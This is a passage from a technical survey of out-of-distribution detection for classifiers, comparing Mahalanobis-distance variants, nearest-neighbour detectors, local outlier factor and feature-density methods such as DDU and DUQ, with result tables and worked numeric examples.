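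Ren and colleagues compared the scores on image networks and on a network that classifies DNA fragments of 250 letters. The DNA network was trained on ten classes of bacteria, and 60 other classes served as unfamiliar data. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Plain distance | Relative distance | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 74.91 | 81.01 | 80.14 |
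| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 88.49 | 89.71 | 89.27 |
| Known bacteria, other bacteria | 53.10 | 68.98 | 66.53 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10, fine-tuned ViT | 94.42 | 93.09 | 92.30 |

The relative distance was better than the plain one on all three networks trained from scratch, but it beat softmax confidence by only 0.4 to 2.5 points. The subtraction also helped when Ren and colleagues replaced both Gaussians with normalizing flows, which are more flexible density models, raising the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 76.10% to 78.34%.

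On the DNA data, the plain distance also got worse as training went on. Between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, the network's test accuracy rose from 82.20% to 85.71%, but the plain distance's AUROC fell from 66.19% to 53.10%, which is barely better than chance. The relative distance improved along with accuracy and then levelled off.

The plain distance outperformed the version with the subtraction on the ViT, which was pretrained on a large image collection and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning had made most directions informative, which would leave little for the subtraction to cancel.

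Müller and Hein's results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet fit the idea of a blind spot. The relative distance lowered FPR95 from 69.9% to 58.2% on NINCO, whose images closely resemble ImageNet's. But it raised the average FPR95 from 49.5% to 62.5% over five unfamiliar datasets, which include NINCO and pictures of textures. Two larger ResNets showed the same pattern.

### The probability of a new class

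*A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Cowan and colleagues, 2026) connected the relative distance to the Dirichlet process mixture, a much older statistical model in which a new input can always come from an unseen class. The probability that the input belongs to known class c is proportional to N_c p(z | class c), where N_c is the number of training examples in the class. The probability that it belongs to a new class is proportional to α p(z), where p(z) is the density of features averaged over all the classes possible under the model. A larger α makes new classes more probable.

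If all classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, and the class averages also follow a Gaussian, the log odds that an input belongs to a known class are close to −½ R(z) plus a constant, where R(z) is the relative distance. Linderman and colleagues proved this for large classes whose averages lie far apart compared with the spread within each class. A gap of up to log K can remain, because the mixture adds up the evidence from all K classes while the relative distance uses only the closest one. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the AUROCs of the log odds and the relative distance were within 0.01 points of each other. In these tests the relative distance also beat the plain one on far-OOD data, by 82.97% to 69.29% on CIFAR-100, so its blind spot doesn't always make detection worse.

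The mixture model can also drop the assumption of a shared covariance. Linderman and colleagues give each class its own covariance but pull it towards a common one, with a strength they estimate from the training data. An infinitely strong pull makes all the covariances equal, and a very weak one lets the model estimate each almost independently.

The gains were small on CIFAR-10 and did not carry over to ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, using a full covariance matrix for each class raised the AUROC from 89.83% to 90.63% for near OOD and from 92.42% to 93.50% for far OOD. On ImageNet, the same version reached only 70.66% for near OOD, compared with 80.03% for the relative distance. Each class's matrix has about 295,000 distinct entries, and the matrices overfit even when shrunk towards a common matrix.

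A simpler version keeps one variance per feature and adds a scale factor for each class. It reached 80.98% for near OOD on ImageNet but dropped from 92.59% to 90.72% for far OOD. On CIFAR-100, none of the versions with separate covariances beat the relative distance for near or far OOD. In simulations, separate covariances helped most when classes differed strongly in shape and had few examples.

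Linderman and colleagues added the scale factor because ImageNet classes that varied more than average in one direction tended to vary more in almost every other direction too. A shared covariance is therefore too wide for compact classes and too narrow for spread-out ones.

### Feature length

Müller and Hein traced much of the failure on networks such as SwinV2-B to the length of feature vectors. Vectors drawn from a high-dimensional Gaussian vary little in length. For a Gaussian with 1,024 independent features, each with average 0 and variance 1, nearly all vectors have lengths between 30 and 34. Simulated features that Müller and Hein drew from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B's features also varied little in length, but the real features varied far more, both between classes and within them.

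To measure how poorly the shared covariance fit each class, they averaged the squared relative difference between a class's variance and the shared variance over random directions. The average was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, so a class's variance typically differed from the shared variance by about half the shared value. It was 0.05 for the ViT on which the distance worked well, which was trained with augreg, a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularization.

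A small example shows why short vectors can pass as familiar. Suppose the average feature vector has length 100 for class A and length 400 for class B, and the two averages point in different directions. In each of 100 other directions, the features have a standard deviation of 1 in class A and 4 in class B. If both classes are equally common, the shared variance in each of these directions is (1 + 16)/2 = 8.5. The squared distance of a typical familiar input is then about 12 (100 × 1/8.5) in class A and about 188 (100 × 16/8.5) in class B. An unfamiliar input that lies three of class A's standard deviations from A's average in each of the 100 directions has a squared distance of about 106. It should be easy to detect, but any threshold that accepts most of class B will also accept it.

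On SwinV2-B, short feature vectors got low distances whether or not the images were familiar, and many unfamiliar images had short vectors. Detection improved when Müller and Hein lengthened the vectors of unfamiliar images and got worse when they shortened them.

Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before computing anything else:

ẑ = z/‖z‖.

The developer estimates the class averages and the covariance from the scaled training vectors and scales each new input the same way. In the example, the features of both classes then have a standard deviation of about 0.01 in each direction, so one covariance fits both. A typical familiar input scores about 100, and the unfamiliar one scores more than 800.

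On SwinV2-B, scaling reduced the mismatch between class variances from 0.26 to 0.12 and made the features' heavy tails lighter. It also spread false alarms more evenly across classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the plain distance wrongly rejected images from 634 of the 1,000 classes, and the scaled distance from 728.

Müller and Hein tested 44 public ImageNet networks on five unfamiliar datasets. The table shows the average FPR95 (%) over them and includes the networks on which scaling the plain distance did not help.

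| Network | Plain | Plain, scaled | Relative | Relative, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 44 networks | 42.5 | 34.9 | 41.8 | 38.9 |
| SwinV2-B | 41.6 | 26.7 | 36.9 | 30.6 |
| ViT-B, augreg | 25.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.5 |
| ViT-L, augreg | 21.0 | 23.9 | 25.2 | 25.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 49.5 | 52.0 | 62.5 | 70.4 |

Scaling improved the plain distance on 41 of the 44 networks and lowered FPR95 by an average of 7.6 points. One network, a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive method, contributed a lot to that average because its FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. Without it, the average gain would still be about 6.6 points. On NINCO alone, the average FPR95 fell from 53.8% to 42.9%.

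The two augreg ViTs in the table already had feature lengths close to what a Gaussian predicts, so scaling had little to correct. The augreg training recipe alone doesn't explain this, because scaling helped on smaller ViTs trained with it. ResNet-50 is a less clear exception, because scaling raised its average FPR95 over the five datasets but lowered it on NINCO from 69.9% to 61.0%. Scaling also made the relative distance perform worse on all three plain ResNets in the study.

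Scaling had its clearest effect on synthetic images that should be easy to recognise as unfamiliar. Bitterwolf and colleagues, who assembled NINCO, made 17 sets of such images, such as noise and plain colours, and found that Mahalanobis detectors often accepted them as familiar. Images with little variation tend to produce weak activity in the network and therefore short feature vectors. Müller and Hein counted a detector as failing a test if it accepted at least 10% of the images in a set. With SwinV2, the plain distance failed 10 of the 17 tests and the scaled distance failed none. With a ViT pretrained on images and captions, scaling reduced the failures from 14 to none.

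Scaling discards the length of the feature vector, and some other detectors treat a short vector as a sign of unfamiliarity. But length is not a reliable signal by itself. Müller and Hein found that on ordinary pretrained networks, unfamiliar images can also have longer vectors than familiar ones.

### Choosing how strongly to scale

Janiak and colleagues turned the choice between original and unit-length features into a continuous one. They replace each feature vector with

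z/‖z‖^β,

which keeps its direction and changes its length from ‖z‖ to ‖z‖^(1−β). With β = 0 the features stay as they are, and with β = 1 they all have length 1. With β = 0.5, vectors of length 100 and 400 end up with lengths 10 and 20, so some of the difference remains. Negative values of β exaggerate differences in length. The best value varied widely between networks and unfamiliar datasets, and was sometimes negative.

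To choose β without unfamiliar data, Janiak and colleagues looked for properties of familiar features that predict how well the distance works, and settled on the product m|s|. The local dimension m is the number of directions in which the data spread out around a typical point. They estimate it from how quickly distances grow from a point's nearest neighbour to its 50th nearest. The spectral slope s describes how fast the variances λⱼ of the shared covariance shrink from largest to smallest, measured as the slope of a straight line fitted to their logarithms. Across networks, detection tended to be better when m|s| was lower.

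For a given network, the developer computes m|s| on held-out familiar images for values of β between −2 and 2. The developer then chooses the β inside that range at which the product differs most from the average of its values at the two ends. On most networks the product rises and then falls as β increases, so the chosen β is at the peak. This seems to conflict with the finding that lower products are better. Janiak and colleagues reply that a pattern across networks need not hold for different scalings of one network, but the rule is then supported mainly by its results.

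Across 12 transformers and the five unfamiliar datasets that Müller and Hein used, FPR95 averaged 37.2% with the original features, 36.0% with unit-length features and 35.3% with the chosen β. For the relative distance, the averages were 37.2%, 36.1% and 35.8%. The rule for choosing β was most useful where unit-length scaling did harm. On one ViT, unit-length scaling raised FPR95 from 35.7% to 38.7%, and the chosen β brought it back to 35.8%. The rule is worth having as a safeguard against such cases, but on average it lowers FPR95 by less than a percentage point more than unit-length scaling does.

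### Corrections on top of unit length

Later detectors start from unit-length features and also change the score. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* adjusts the covariance Σ for each input, replacing it with Σ − ffᵀ, where f is the part of the input's feature vector that lies in the low-variance directions. The stated aim is to make the distance more sensitive in the direction of the input by shrinking the covariance there.

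The algebra points the other way. In the paper's ImageNet measurements, p = fᵀΣ⁻¹f is far above 1. For an input that deviates from a class average by v, the Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard rule for inverting such matrices, gives

vᵀ(Σ − ffᵀ)⁻¹v = vᵀΣ⁻¹v − (vᵀΣ⁻¹f)²/(p − 1).

When p is above 1, the adjustment can only lower the squared distance, by reducing the contribution of low-variance directions. The method therefore seems to be another way to correct for uninformative directions.

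The method lowered average FPR95 across four ImageNet networks from 58.42% with the plain distance to 49.72%. Most of that improvement came from a ResNet-50, where FPR95 fell from 80.63% to 51.77%. Scaling the features to unit length without the adjustment lowered it to 60.43% on this network, about two thirds of the improvement. On a ViT, FPR95 barely changed, at 26.94% against 27.11% with the plain distance.

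*MahaVar* uses an input's distances to all classes instead of only the nearest. The idea comes from neural collapse, a pattern that classifiers approach when training continues long after they fit the training data perfectly. The features of each class shrink towards their average, while the class averages become equally distant from each other and equally distant from their common centre. The output weights line up with the class averages, so the network in effect assigns each input to the class with the nearest average.

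In such a network, a familiar input is close to one class average and about equally far from all the others. Suppose there are ten classes and a familiar input has a squared distance of 0 to its own class and 100 to each of the other nine. The variance of these distances is 900. If an unfamiliar input has a squared distance of 60 to the nearest class and 100 to each of the others, the variance is only 144. MahaVar therefore subtracts α times this variance from the nearest-class distance, which makes an input look more familiar if it is much closer to one class than to the others.

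Averaged over three ImageNet networks, this lowered FPR95 from 47.42% for Mahalanobis++ to 44.74% and raised AUROC from 87.75% to 88.64%. FPR95 also fell from 49.64% to 45.56% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.33% to 68.03% on CIFAR-100. The variance is useful only as a supplement, since by itself it had an AUROC of 59.91% on ImageNet.

The gain depends on the network. In the test, AUROC rose by 0.30 points on the ViT and by about 1.2 points on each of the other two networks. The ViT has 768 features, too few for a thousand class averages to be equally far apart, which requires at least 999 dimensions.

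The weight α also means that the method again has to be tuned on unfamiliar images. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.1, and on ResNet-50 a value of 0.2 lowered the AUROC on the tuning images from 92.75% to 89.30%. For ImageNet, these images came from OpenImage-O, which also supplied one of the five test sets. A variant that replaces the weighted difference with a ratio needs no α, and on ResNet-50 its FPR95 was slightly lower than the tuned version's, 39.96% against 41.27%.

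## Distance to the nearest training examples

Even with its corrections, the Mahalanobis distance reduces each class to an average and a covariance. A detector can instead keep the training features and measure how far a new input's features are from the closest ones. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) developed this idea for deep classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, after a statistical test rejected the assumption that each class's features are Gaussian. Their detector uses neither a covariance matrix nor class labels.

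### The procedure

The developer runs all training images through the network, takes the feature vectors from the last layer before the output, divides each by its length and stores the results. For a new input, the detector scales the feature vector in the same way to get z, computes the ordinary distance from z to every stored vector, and sorts the distances from smallest to largest. The score is the k-th smallest,

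r_k(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖,

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th nearest stored vector. The detector flags the input if this distance exceeds the threshold.

After scaling, all vectors lie on a sphere of radius 1, and the distance between two of them depends only on the angle θ between them:

‖u − v‖ = 2 sin(θ/2).

Vectors 10° apart have a distance of 0.17, vectors 60° apart a distance of 1.0, and opposite vectors a distance of 2.

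With two features, the sphere is a circle. Suppose k = 2 and the detector has stored four vectors, two from one class at 0° and 20° and two from another at 140° and 160°. A new input at 10° is 10° from its two nearest neighbours and scores 0.17. An input at 80° is 60° from its two nearest neighbours and scores 1.0, so a threshold of 0.5 flags only the input at 80°. If the training data included a stray image at 80°, the nearest distance would drop to zero, but the second-nearest would still be 1.0. Using the k-th neighbour rather than the first protects the score against a few odd training examples.

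### Why the distance estimates density

If the k-th neighbour of z lies at a distance r_k, a ball of that radius around z contains k of the n stored vectors, or a share k/n of the training data. Dividing this share by the size of the ball gives an estimate of the density at z,

p̂(z) = k / (c · n · r_k^(m−1)),

where m is the number of features and c is a constant. The exponent is m − 1 because the surface of a sphere has one dimension fewer than the space around it. In the example, both inputs need a ball that holds half of the stored vectors. Around 10° this half fits into an arc of 20°, which makes 2.5% of the data per degree. Around 80° it takes an arc of 120°, or about 0.4% per degree.

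A larger distance always means a lower density estimate, so a threshold on the distance is also a threshold on the estimated density. This is also true of the Mahalanobis distance and the Gaussian density, but the kNN estimate can fit data of any shape.

The estimate approaches the true density as the stored set grows, but very slowly when there are many features. The error bound that Sun and colleagues cite contains the term (k/n)^(1/(m−1)), which should be close to zero for a good estimate. With their ImageNet settings of k = 1,000, n = 1.28 million and m = 2,048, the term is 0.997, and a stored set a thousand times larger would lower it only to 0.993. Real features probably vary in far fewer than 2,047 directions, so the estimate may be much better than the bound suggests, but evidence for the method has to come from tests.

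### What the theorem assumes

Sun and colleagues also prove that their detector makes the same decisions as a Bayes classifier that uses estimated densities and accepts an input when the probability that it is familiar is at least β. This classifier also needs a density for unfamiliar inputs, which they assume is constant wherever the density of familiar features falls below a cut-off and zero elsewhere. This is close to the default assumption behind Bishop's 1994 proposal, and it justifies a threshold on the familiar density for the same reason.

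The cut-off in the proof is the same as the detector's threshold, so the assumption places every unfamiliar input in the region that the detector rejects. This rules out the errors that FPR95 counts. Near-OOD inputs are the most likely to violate the assumption, because their features may fall among those of familiar images. The theorem does not show how often that happens. It also gives no reason to prefer kNN to other density estimates, since the same proof would work with any of them.

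### Vector length, k and the size of the stored set

Sun and colleagues tested which design choices matter by varying them on a ResNet-50 they had trained on ImageNet with a contrastive method. Scaling the feature vectors to unit length had the largest effect, lowering FPR95 by 61 points. Familiar images had longer feature vectors on this network, and differences in length can hide similarity in direction. For example, two vectors of lengths 10 and 20 that point the same way are 10 apart, the same distance as two vectors of length 10 at an angle of 60°.

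The gain may be smaller on other networks, because contrastive training already compares features mainly by direction and because unfamiliar images do not always have shorter feature vectors than familiar ones.

The best k was 1,000 when the detector stored all of ImageNet and 10 when it stored a random 1% of the images. The ratio k/n is the same in both cases, as the density formula would suggest, because the formula depends on k and n only through that ratio. A developer who stores fewer vectors should therefore reduce k in proportion. With k adjusted, 1% of ImageNet worked nearly as well as all of it (FPR95 of 39.18% versus 38.47%). On a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, the smaller set did slightly better (54.32% versus 54.68%).

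These values of k are large relative to the class sizes. ImageNet has about 1,280 images per class, so if the classes are well separated, the 1,000th neighbour of a familiar image lies towards the far side of its own class. The score then measures the distance to most of a class rather than to a few similar images. This could cause trouble when class sizes are uneven. If a class had only 300 training images, the 1,000th neighbour of any image in it would have to come from another class, and the detector might flag the whole class as unfamiliar.

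Using the average distance to the k nearest neighbours instead of the distance to the k-th neighbour made almost no difference. Capping unusually large feature values before scoring, a technique called ReAct, lowered FPR95 from 38.47% to 26.45%.

### Memory and search

Storing 2,048 features for each of 1.28 million images takes about 10.5 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and storing them for only 1% of the images takes about 105 megabytes. The Mahalanobis distance needs about 25 megabytes for the same network, however many training images there are.

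An exact search compares the new vector with every stored one, which takes about 2.6 billion multiplications for the full set. On Sun and colleagues' hardware, scoring an image took 10.31 milliseconds with the full set and 7.04 milliseconds with 1% of it. Softmax confidence also took 7.04 milliseconds, so searching the smaller set added no measurable time.

The reported time of 35.83 milliseconds for the Mahalanobis distance probably reflects the implementation. If the class averages are transformed in advance, computing the distance takes about six million multiplications, far fewer than searching all of ImageNet. For larger collections, search libraries such as Faiss can find approximate neighbours without comparing the input with every stored vector.

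Keeping the training examples, rather than only a covariance matrix, lets people check the detector's decisions against them. Bukhsh and Saeed (2022), in *On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, point out that an operator can listen to the training clips closest to a flagged recording and judge whether the detector was right.

### Nearest neighbours against the Mahalanobis distance

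The evidence about which distance works better changed between 2022 and 2025. The table gives the average FPR95 in percent. "Scaled" means the Mahalanobis distance also uses unit-length features.

| Source | Familiar data and network | kNN | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 29.15 | 37.94 | – |
| Sun and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 54.68 | 87.43 | – |
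| Sun and colleagues | ImageNet, ViT-B | 38.0 | 63.2 | – |
| Müller and Hein | CIFAR-10, 5 networks | 30.70 | 33.82 | 24.51 |
| Müller and Hein | CIFAR-100, 8 networks | 50.86 | 52.52 | 44.13 |
| Müller and Hein | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 67.8 | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| Müller and Hein | ImageNet, contrastive ResNet-50 | 47.0 | 95.5 | 44.5 |
| Müller and Hein | ImageNet, 44 networks | 48.9 | 42.5 | 34.9 |

In 2022, kNN had the best average with all three networks, but results differed widely between datasets. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis distance was better on three of the five unfamiliar datasets, including house numbers, where its FPR95 was 9.24% compared with 27.97% for kNN. Its average was worse because it did very badly on the other two. On ImageNet, much of kNN's good average with the ordinary ResNet-50 came from pictures of textures, where its FPR95 was 10.90%. On photographs of plants and animals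 and on scenes from Places365, it did worse than softmax confidence.

In a 2025 comparison on 44 ImageNet networks, kNN beat the plain Mahalanobis distance on only nine, and the scaled distance beat kNN on all 44.

Part of the explanation is that the earlier comparison scaled the features for kNN, while the Mahalanobis distance usually uses the unscaled ones. On the contrastive ResNet-50 that Müller and Hein tested, the Mahalanobis distance did far worse than kNN when it used unscaled features, but slightly better than kNN when it used scaled ones.

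Scaling doesn't account for everything, though. On the ordinary ResNet-50 of 2025, even the plain distance beat kNN, by 49.5% to 67.8%, whereas in 2022 it had lost by more than 30 points with the same architecture. The two networks were trained differently, and their ImageNet accuracy was 75.1% in 2022 and 80.9% in 2025. The tests also differed. Two of the four datasets Sun and colleagues used were collections of scenes, which Müller and Hein replaced with three other datasets, including the near-OOD set NINCO. The published results do not separate the effects of the network and the test data.

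Scaling doesn't easily explain another result from 2022. On their contrastive ResNet-50, Sun and colleagues compared kNN with SSD+, a detector that applies the Mahalanobis distance to unit-length features. SSD+ had an FPR95 of 63.24%, compared with 38.47% for kNN. Müller and Hein, meanwhile, used k = 1,000 for every ImageNet network, as the 2022 paper recommends, and some networks might have done better with a different k.

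With scaled features, both methods use only the direction of a feature vector, so vector length cannot explain why the Mahalanobis distance now does better. kNN probably does worse because it gives equal weight to deviations in every direction, so it can miss small but unusual deviations in directions where familiar features hardly vary. This would fit the results for the augreg ViTs, whose features are close to Gaussian. On the largest augreg ViT, the plain Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 21.0%, and kNN had 50.6%.

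For current ImageNet classifiers, the scaled Mahalanobis distance is therefore the better default. The case for kNN is stronger when class labels are missing or a Gaussian fits the data badly.

### Comparing an input with its neighbourhood

Local outlier factor is an older method that divides the density around an input's neighbours by the density around the input itself. Suppose one input lies 0.6 from its neighbours, which are 0.5 apart, and another lies 0.2 from neighbours that are only 0.05 apart. The first input is more unfamiliar by kNN distance, but the second is more unfamiliar by local outlier factor, because it is four times as far from its neighbours as they are from each other, compared with 1.2 times for the first.

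Local outlier factor adjusts for how tightly packed the training examples are around an input's nearest neighbours. This makes sense if some familiar classes are much more spread out than others, but it made detection worse in tests. With a contrastive ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues found an FPR95 of 40.06% for local outlier factor and 11.07% for kNN, using 50 neighbours for both. This may be because unfamiliar inputs often land in sparse regions where the nearest training examples are far apart, so the adjustment makes them look normal.

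The same ranking held for sound. Bukhsh and Saeed trained a small network to recognise vocal sounds such as coughs and sneezes and tested it on seven unfamiliar audio datasets. The average FPR95 was 70.74% for local outlier factor, 64.43% for softmax confidence and 43.94% for kNN. Near OOD was again the harder case. With a second network, trained on 31 spoken English keywords, kNN accepted 9.75% of environmental sounds but 52.29% of the clips in another collection of spoken commands.

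### Combining neighbours with the network's outputs

NNGuide, a detector from 2023, multiplies the network's confidence by a measure of how close the input is to stored training features. It measures confidence with the energy score, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the outputs, which is high if at least one output is large. An input needs both high confidence and close neighbours to count as clearly familiar.

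NNGuide, which combines the kNN and energy scores, can do better than either alone or much worse. Across the 44 ImageNet networks of Müller and Hein, it had an average FPR95 of 44.8%, better than 48.9% for kNN and 53.0% for the energy score. On five CIFAR-10 networks, it had 71.89%, while kNN had 30.70% and the energy score 27.08%.

### Distances for parts of an image

A car's vision system has to identify which part of a scene is unfamiliar, so a single score for the whole image isn't enough. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (Galesso, Argus and Brox, 2022) applies kNN to segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. Such a network computes a feature vector for each position on a grid across the image. The detector averages the distances from each vector to the three nearest of 100,000 stored vectors from the training scenes, then enlarges the resulting grid of scores to the size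 of the image.

They tested kNN on RoadAnomaly, a set of road images containing unexpected objects such as animals. They measured average precision, which summarises the share of flagged pixels that really are unfamiliar across all thresholds. With a ViT, the precision was 56.39% for a score based on the network's outputs and 79.47% for kNN. Switching to a ResNet-50 made more difference than switching scores, as precision fell to 28.58% for the output-based score and 27.81% for kNN. Adding the two scores together raised it to 33.55%.

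Galesso and colleagues suspected that large feature vectors might be part of the problem, because the nearest and farthest points tend to be almost equally far away in high-dimensional spaces. In their tests, the distances did not become nearly equal. Shortening the feature vectors improved detection with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, but not with a ViT whose vectors were the same size (384 dimensions).

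The method needs more computation than it does for whole images because every grid position needs its own search. An image of 1280 × 720 pixels, divided into patches of 16 × 16, would need 3,600 searches. The grid is also coarse, so the method has more trouble with small objects such as lost cargo on the road.

### Combining neighbours with the Mahalanobis distance

Since kNN and the Mahalanobis distance fail on different data, a detector might gain from using both. Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, add two logarithms,

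S(x) = −√m · log r_k + log g(x),

so that a higher score means a more familiar input. Here r_k is the kNN distance between unit-length features from the last layer, m is the number of those features, and g is a Gaussian density. Taken literally, the kNN density estimate would call for a weight of m − 1 on log r_k. With 512 features, the square root reduces that weight from 511 to about 23, which keeps the neighbour term from overwhelming the Gaussian one.

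The Gaussian uses different features, the smallest and largest values that enter each activation layer. With only two numbers per layer, the covariance matrix stays small. These features also retain the size of the network's responses, which unit-length scaling removes from the other term. One Gaussian describes all classes, and the method adds 1 to each diagonal entry of its covariance matrix.

The table shows AUROC in percent for a ResNet-18 on the two CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

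| Familiar data | Near OOD, kNN | Near OOD, COMBOOD | Far OOD, kNN | Far OOD, COMBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.64 | 91.13 | 92.96 | 94.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.18 | 78.76 | 82.40 | 85.86 |
| ImageNet | 80.81 | 81.38 | 98.01 | 98.44 |

Most of the far-OOD gain on CIFAR-100 comes from images of house numbers, where AUROC rose from 84.15% to 97.69%. The Gaussian term alone reached 98.78% on those images. On near OOD for CIFAR-100, it reached only 70.82% alone, and adding it to the neighbour term gave a worse result than kNN alone. The formula cannot give the weaker term less weight, and Rajasekaran and colleagues list the fixed combination as a limitation.

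The combination helped more on scanned documents. Among 500 test images, kNN misjudged 79 (15.8%) and COMBOOD misjudged 39 (7.8%).

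## Fitting richer density models to features

kNN can follow features of any shape, but it has to store training vectors to do so. A density model with more freedom than one shared covariance can also follow the data closely, and it needs no stored examples after fitting. The usual choices are a Gaussian mixture, in which each class has its own covariance matrix, and a normalizing flow, a neural network that learns the density. Both need more data than a shared covariance, and neither helps if the classifier has already mapped unfamiliar inputs onto familiar features.

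### From the nearest class to a mixture

A mixture with one Gaussian per class has the log density

log p(z) = log ∑ β_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c), summed over all classes c,

where N is the Gaussian density and β_c is the share of the training data in class c. The logarithm of a single term is

log β_c − ½ D_c²(z) − ½ log det Σ_c + constant.

D_c² now uses the covariance of class c alone, and the determinant det Σ_c measures how much space the class takes up.

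The Mahalanobis detector uses only the nearest class, while the mixture sums the densities of all K classes. As with the Dirichlet process mixture, this adds at most log K to the log density. For a thousand classes that is 6.9, which is small compared with squared distances in the hundreds.

The determinant matters more. With a shared covariance it is the same for every class and drops out, but with separate covariances it lowers the density of spread-out classes. In the earlier example, classes A and B have standard deviations of 1 and 4 in each of 100 directions. Leaving out constants, a typical input has a log density of −50 in class A and −189 in class B. The unfamiliar input that passed under the shared covariance is three standard deviations from A's average in every direction. Its log density is −450, so the mixture flags it.

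An input 1.6 standard deviations from A's mean in every direction scores −128, so by density it is more familiar than a typical member of B. But its squared distance to A is 256, while A's own members average about 100. The nearest-class distance with separate covariances would flag this input as unfamiliar, so density and distance no longer agree.

Separate covariances also require enough examples in every class. Wide-ResNet-28-10, a common network for CIFAR images, has 640 features. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, but CIFAR-100 has only 500, so its class covariances can't be inverted without shrinkage or a similar fix.

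### Feature collapse

Training a classifier rewards only the information that separates its classes. Suppose each input consists of two numbers, the classes differ only in the first, and the network's single feature is that first number. The familiar input (3, 0) and the unfamiliar input (3, 100) then both have the feature 3, so any score computed from it, including a density model's, is the same for both. Researchers call this loss of information feature collapse.

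*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch et al., 2021) compared three networks trained on handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous, using FashionMNIST's images of clothes as the unfamiliar data. The feature densities of digits and clothes overlapped in LeNet and VGG-16, two older designs, but not in a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation. Because the networks also differ in architecture, this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of spectral normalisation.

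The aim is a network f that keeps distances between inputs within two limits:

K_L ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K_U ‖x − x′‖.

The lower limit prevents different inputs from having the same features, and the upper limit prevents a tiny change to the input from moving the features far.

Residual connections, the defining part of a ResNet, supply the lower limit. They add a block's input to its output, so the block computes h(x) = x + g(x). If g multiplies any distance by at most α, with α below 1, the triangle inequality gives

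(1 − α) ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α) ‖x − x′‖.

Spectral normalisation keeps α small. The method, from *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. The matrix then stretches no vector by more than a factor of 1, and multiplying it by α lowers that limit to α. Without residual connections, this would give only the upper limit, since a layer that outputs only zeros also satisfies it.

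The guarantee weakens with depth. *Multi-Label Out-of-Distribution Detection with Spectral Normalized Joint Energy* (2024) gives the lower and upper limits for L layers as (1 − α)^(L−1) and (1 + α)^(L−1). With α = 0.5 and eleven layers, distances may shrink to a thousandth or grow 58-fold. A complete classifier cannot satisfy the lower limit for all inputs, because a CIFAR image has 3,072 values and no continuous function can map them to 640 features without sending some different images to the same point. Spectral normalisation is therefore better understood as a way to encourage the network to preserve distances, and its value has to be shown in tests.

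The limits also refer to distance between inputs, which for images usually means pixel distance, a poor measure of content. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that a better measure is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. Batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales features, can also stretch distances if an implementation leaves it unconstrained, so *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) extends the constraint to cover it.

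*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) tested what prevents collapse in a ResNet-18. The two-sided constraint reduced collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. Training the network to also reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse. Keeping more information did not always help, since results on coloured digits got worse when the network had to retain colour, which is irrelevant for recognising digits.

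### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Mukhoti and colleagues combined such a network with a Gaussian mixture and called the result Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, or DDU. It works as follows.

1. The developer trains a classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation, using the ordinary softmax loss.
2. After training, the developer runs the training images through the network once and computes the average, the covariance and the share of the data for each class.
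3. For a new input, the network computes the feature vector z in a single pass, and the detector flags the input if the mixture density p(z) is too low.
4. If the density is high enough, the softmax entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes, indicates whether the input is ambiguous.

Unlike the full method of Lee and colleagues, DDU doesn't alter the input, combine layers or tune on unfamiliar data.

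The last two steps separate two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data and shrinks as more data is added. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input itself, such as a digit that could be a 4 or a 9, so more data won't remove it. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained on increasing shares of the ambiguous digits, feature density rose while softmax entropy stayed about the same, as expected from these definitions.

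Softmax entropy alone is a poor guide to unfamiliarity. It is high for familiar inputs that are ambiguous, and for an unfamiliar input it can be high in one network and low in another trained on the same data.

*Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) later built spectral normalisation and a Gaussian feature density into a classifier that outputs an amount of evidence for each class.

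### DUQ and SNGP

DDU measures density after training. Two earlier methods, DUQ and SNGP, instead make the output layer itself depend on distance.

DUQ gives each class a centre in feature space and scores the class by exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance from the input's features to the centre and σ sets how fast the score falls. An input far from all centres gets a low score for every class. To limit feature collapse, DUQ penalises the network during training if its features respond too weakly or too strongly to changes in the input. This penalty makes training slower and less stable than spectral normalisation does.

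DUQ's weakness is ambiguous inputs. A digit halfway between the centres for 4 and 9, 2σ from each, scores only 0.14 for both, so DUQ may treat it like an input unlike any digit.

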